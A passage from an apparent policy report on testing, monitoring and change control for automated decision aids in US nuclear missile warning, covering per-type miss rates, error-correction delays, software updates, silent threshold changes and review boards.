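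Breaking down misses by attack type matters most when an enemy uses a new type of attack. If an aid misses 1 per cent of 990 familiar simulated attacks and all 10 of a new type, its overall miss rate is only 2 per cent. Measuring each type separately also takes many more tests. If an aid misses none of 300 simulated attacks, that is evidence that its overall miss rate is below 1 per cent. But if the 300 are spread evenly over ten types, the 30 tests of each type only support a miss rate below about 10 per cent for that type.

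The last measure is the easiest to neglect, because the average time can fall even when errors take longer to correct. Suppose a crew without an aid settles 90 out of 100 events in three minutes each, but gets the other 10 wrong at first and takes six minutes to correct each one. The average is 3.3 minutes. With an aid, the 90 events take one minute each, but the 10 errors take 12 minutes each to correct because people trust the first verdict and other programs have already acted on it. The average falls to 2.1 minutes, although corrections take twice as long. In the 25-minute schedule for an ICBM attack, a false verdict given when the radar reports, eight minutes in, would stand until minute 20, well into the president's time to decide.

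Testers should report how many errors remain uncorrected after two, five and ten minutes, including any that nobody corrected before the exercise ended. They must time each error until the correction arrives, because in Hawaii most of the delay came after officials had found the mistake. Hayes suggests that Strategic Command's ten secret performance measures already include something similar, the time between reclassifying a missile and sending out the updated message.

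### Changes after the aid enters service

A clean record applies directly only to the software version that produced it. If developers update an aid four times a year, each version handles about 250 events, and even a perfect record supports only the claim that the rate is below 12 false alarms a year. The older record remains relevant if the change is small, which testers can check by running both versions on the same recordings and examining every difference in the results. Updates made urgently in response to events need this comparison most. DOT&E notes that the Missile Defense Agency is still changing the software of THAAD, which intercepts shorter-range missiles, in response to real attacks, and says these updates should go through operational testing.

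New missile types, sensors and data feeds can change an aid's performance even when its software stays the same. The Department of Defense's AI manual tells programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger a new test after deployment. It also requires testers to support timely detection of changes in incoming data, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. Crews should rehearse that return, because an earlier version may not be able to read data from a newer sensor.

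Results from quiet months do not show how the aid will perform in a crisis, so testers should also run it with wartime volumes of data, jammed sensors and relaxed rules for releasing reports. Officials can then approve a crisis configuration in advance and postpone all but urgent updates during a crisis.

Someone could also raise the alarm threshold without telling anyone, perhaps to spare crews false alarms. In the example, raising it from 3.7 to 4 reduces the share of attacks caught from 61 to 50 per cent. The crew would be unlikely to notice, because five years without a false alarm is likely at either threshold, with a probability of about 61 per cent at the old one and 85 per cent at the new one. A change to a sensor's sensitivity, or to a filter that discards tracks before they reach the aid, can have the same effect while the recorded threshold stays at 3.7.

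The system should therefore log each change to its settings with the name of the person who approved it. Every day, an isolated copy of the system with the current software and settings should process a fixed set of recorded raw sensor data. Any difference from the approved results would reveal a change in the processing, whether or not anyone had logged it. Detecting a change in the sensor itself would require a separate calibration check.

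### Who should review changes

Under the 2011 instruction, U.S. Strategic Command's missile warning management office already keeps "strict control" of the system's design and procedures, partly through configuration control boards, which decide on proposed changes. But the office also argues for new warning capabilities, so it may be reluctant to reject an upgrade it has promoted.

An independent tester can counter this. In December 2024, DOT&E rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests. The agency later received full funding to replace one test ship and partial funding for a second, which resolved one of DOT&E's main objections.

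The office now has less capacity for such work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff, and it lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO also asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of classified programmes, and whether the office needs more secure workspace for that oversight. Both questions matter for nuclear warning, much of which is classified.

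The AI manual of December 2024 does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, or reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. Both are excluded until test procedures mature. A board using the manual to approve a language model for a warning centre would therefore have no procedure to follow.

Before the configuration board votes on a software update, independent testers should rerun the withheld tests. The board should include operators from the command centres that receive the warnings. A change to a threshold or base rate also needs approval from the official accountable for the consequences of false alarms and missed attacks. Small changes can add up over several years, which is a reason to examine the whole system in the periodic fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends.

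A crew that discovers a fault during an attack should be able to switch the aid off or move it to a mode that testers have already approved, without waiting for a board to decide. The crew should not be able to install new software or choose a new threshold. The system should notify every command centre of the change immediately, and the board should review it within a day.
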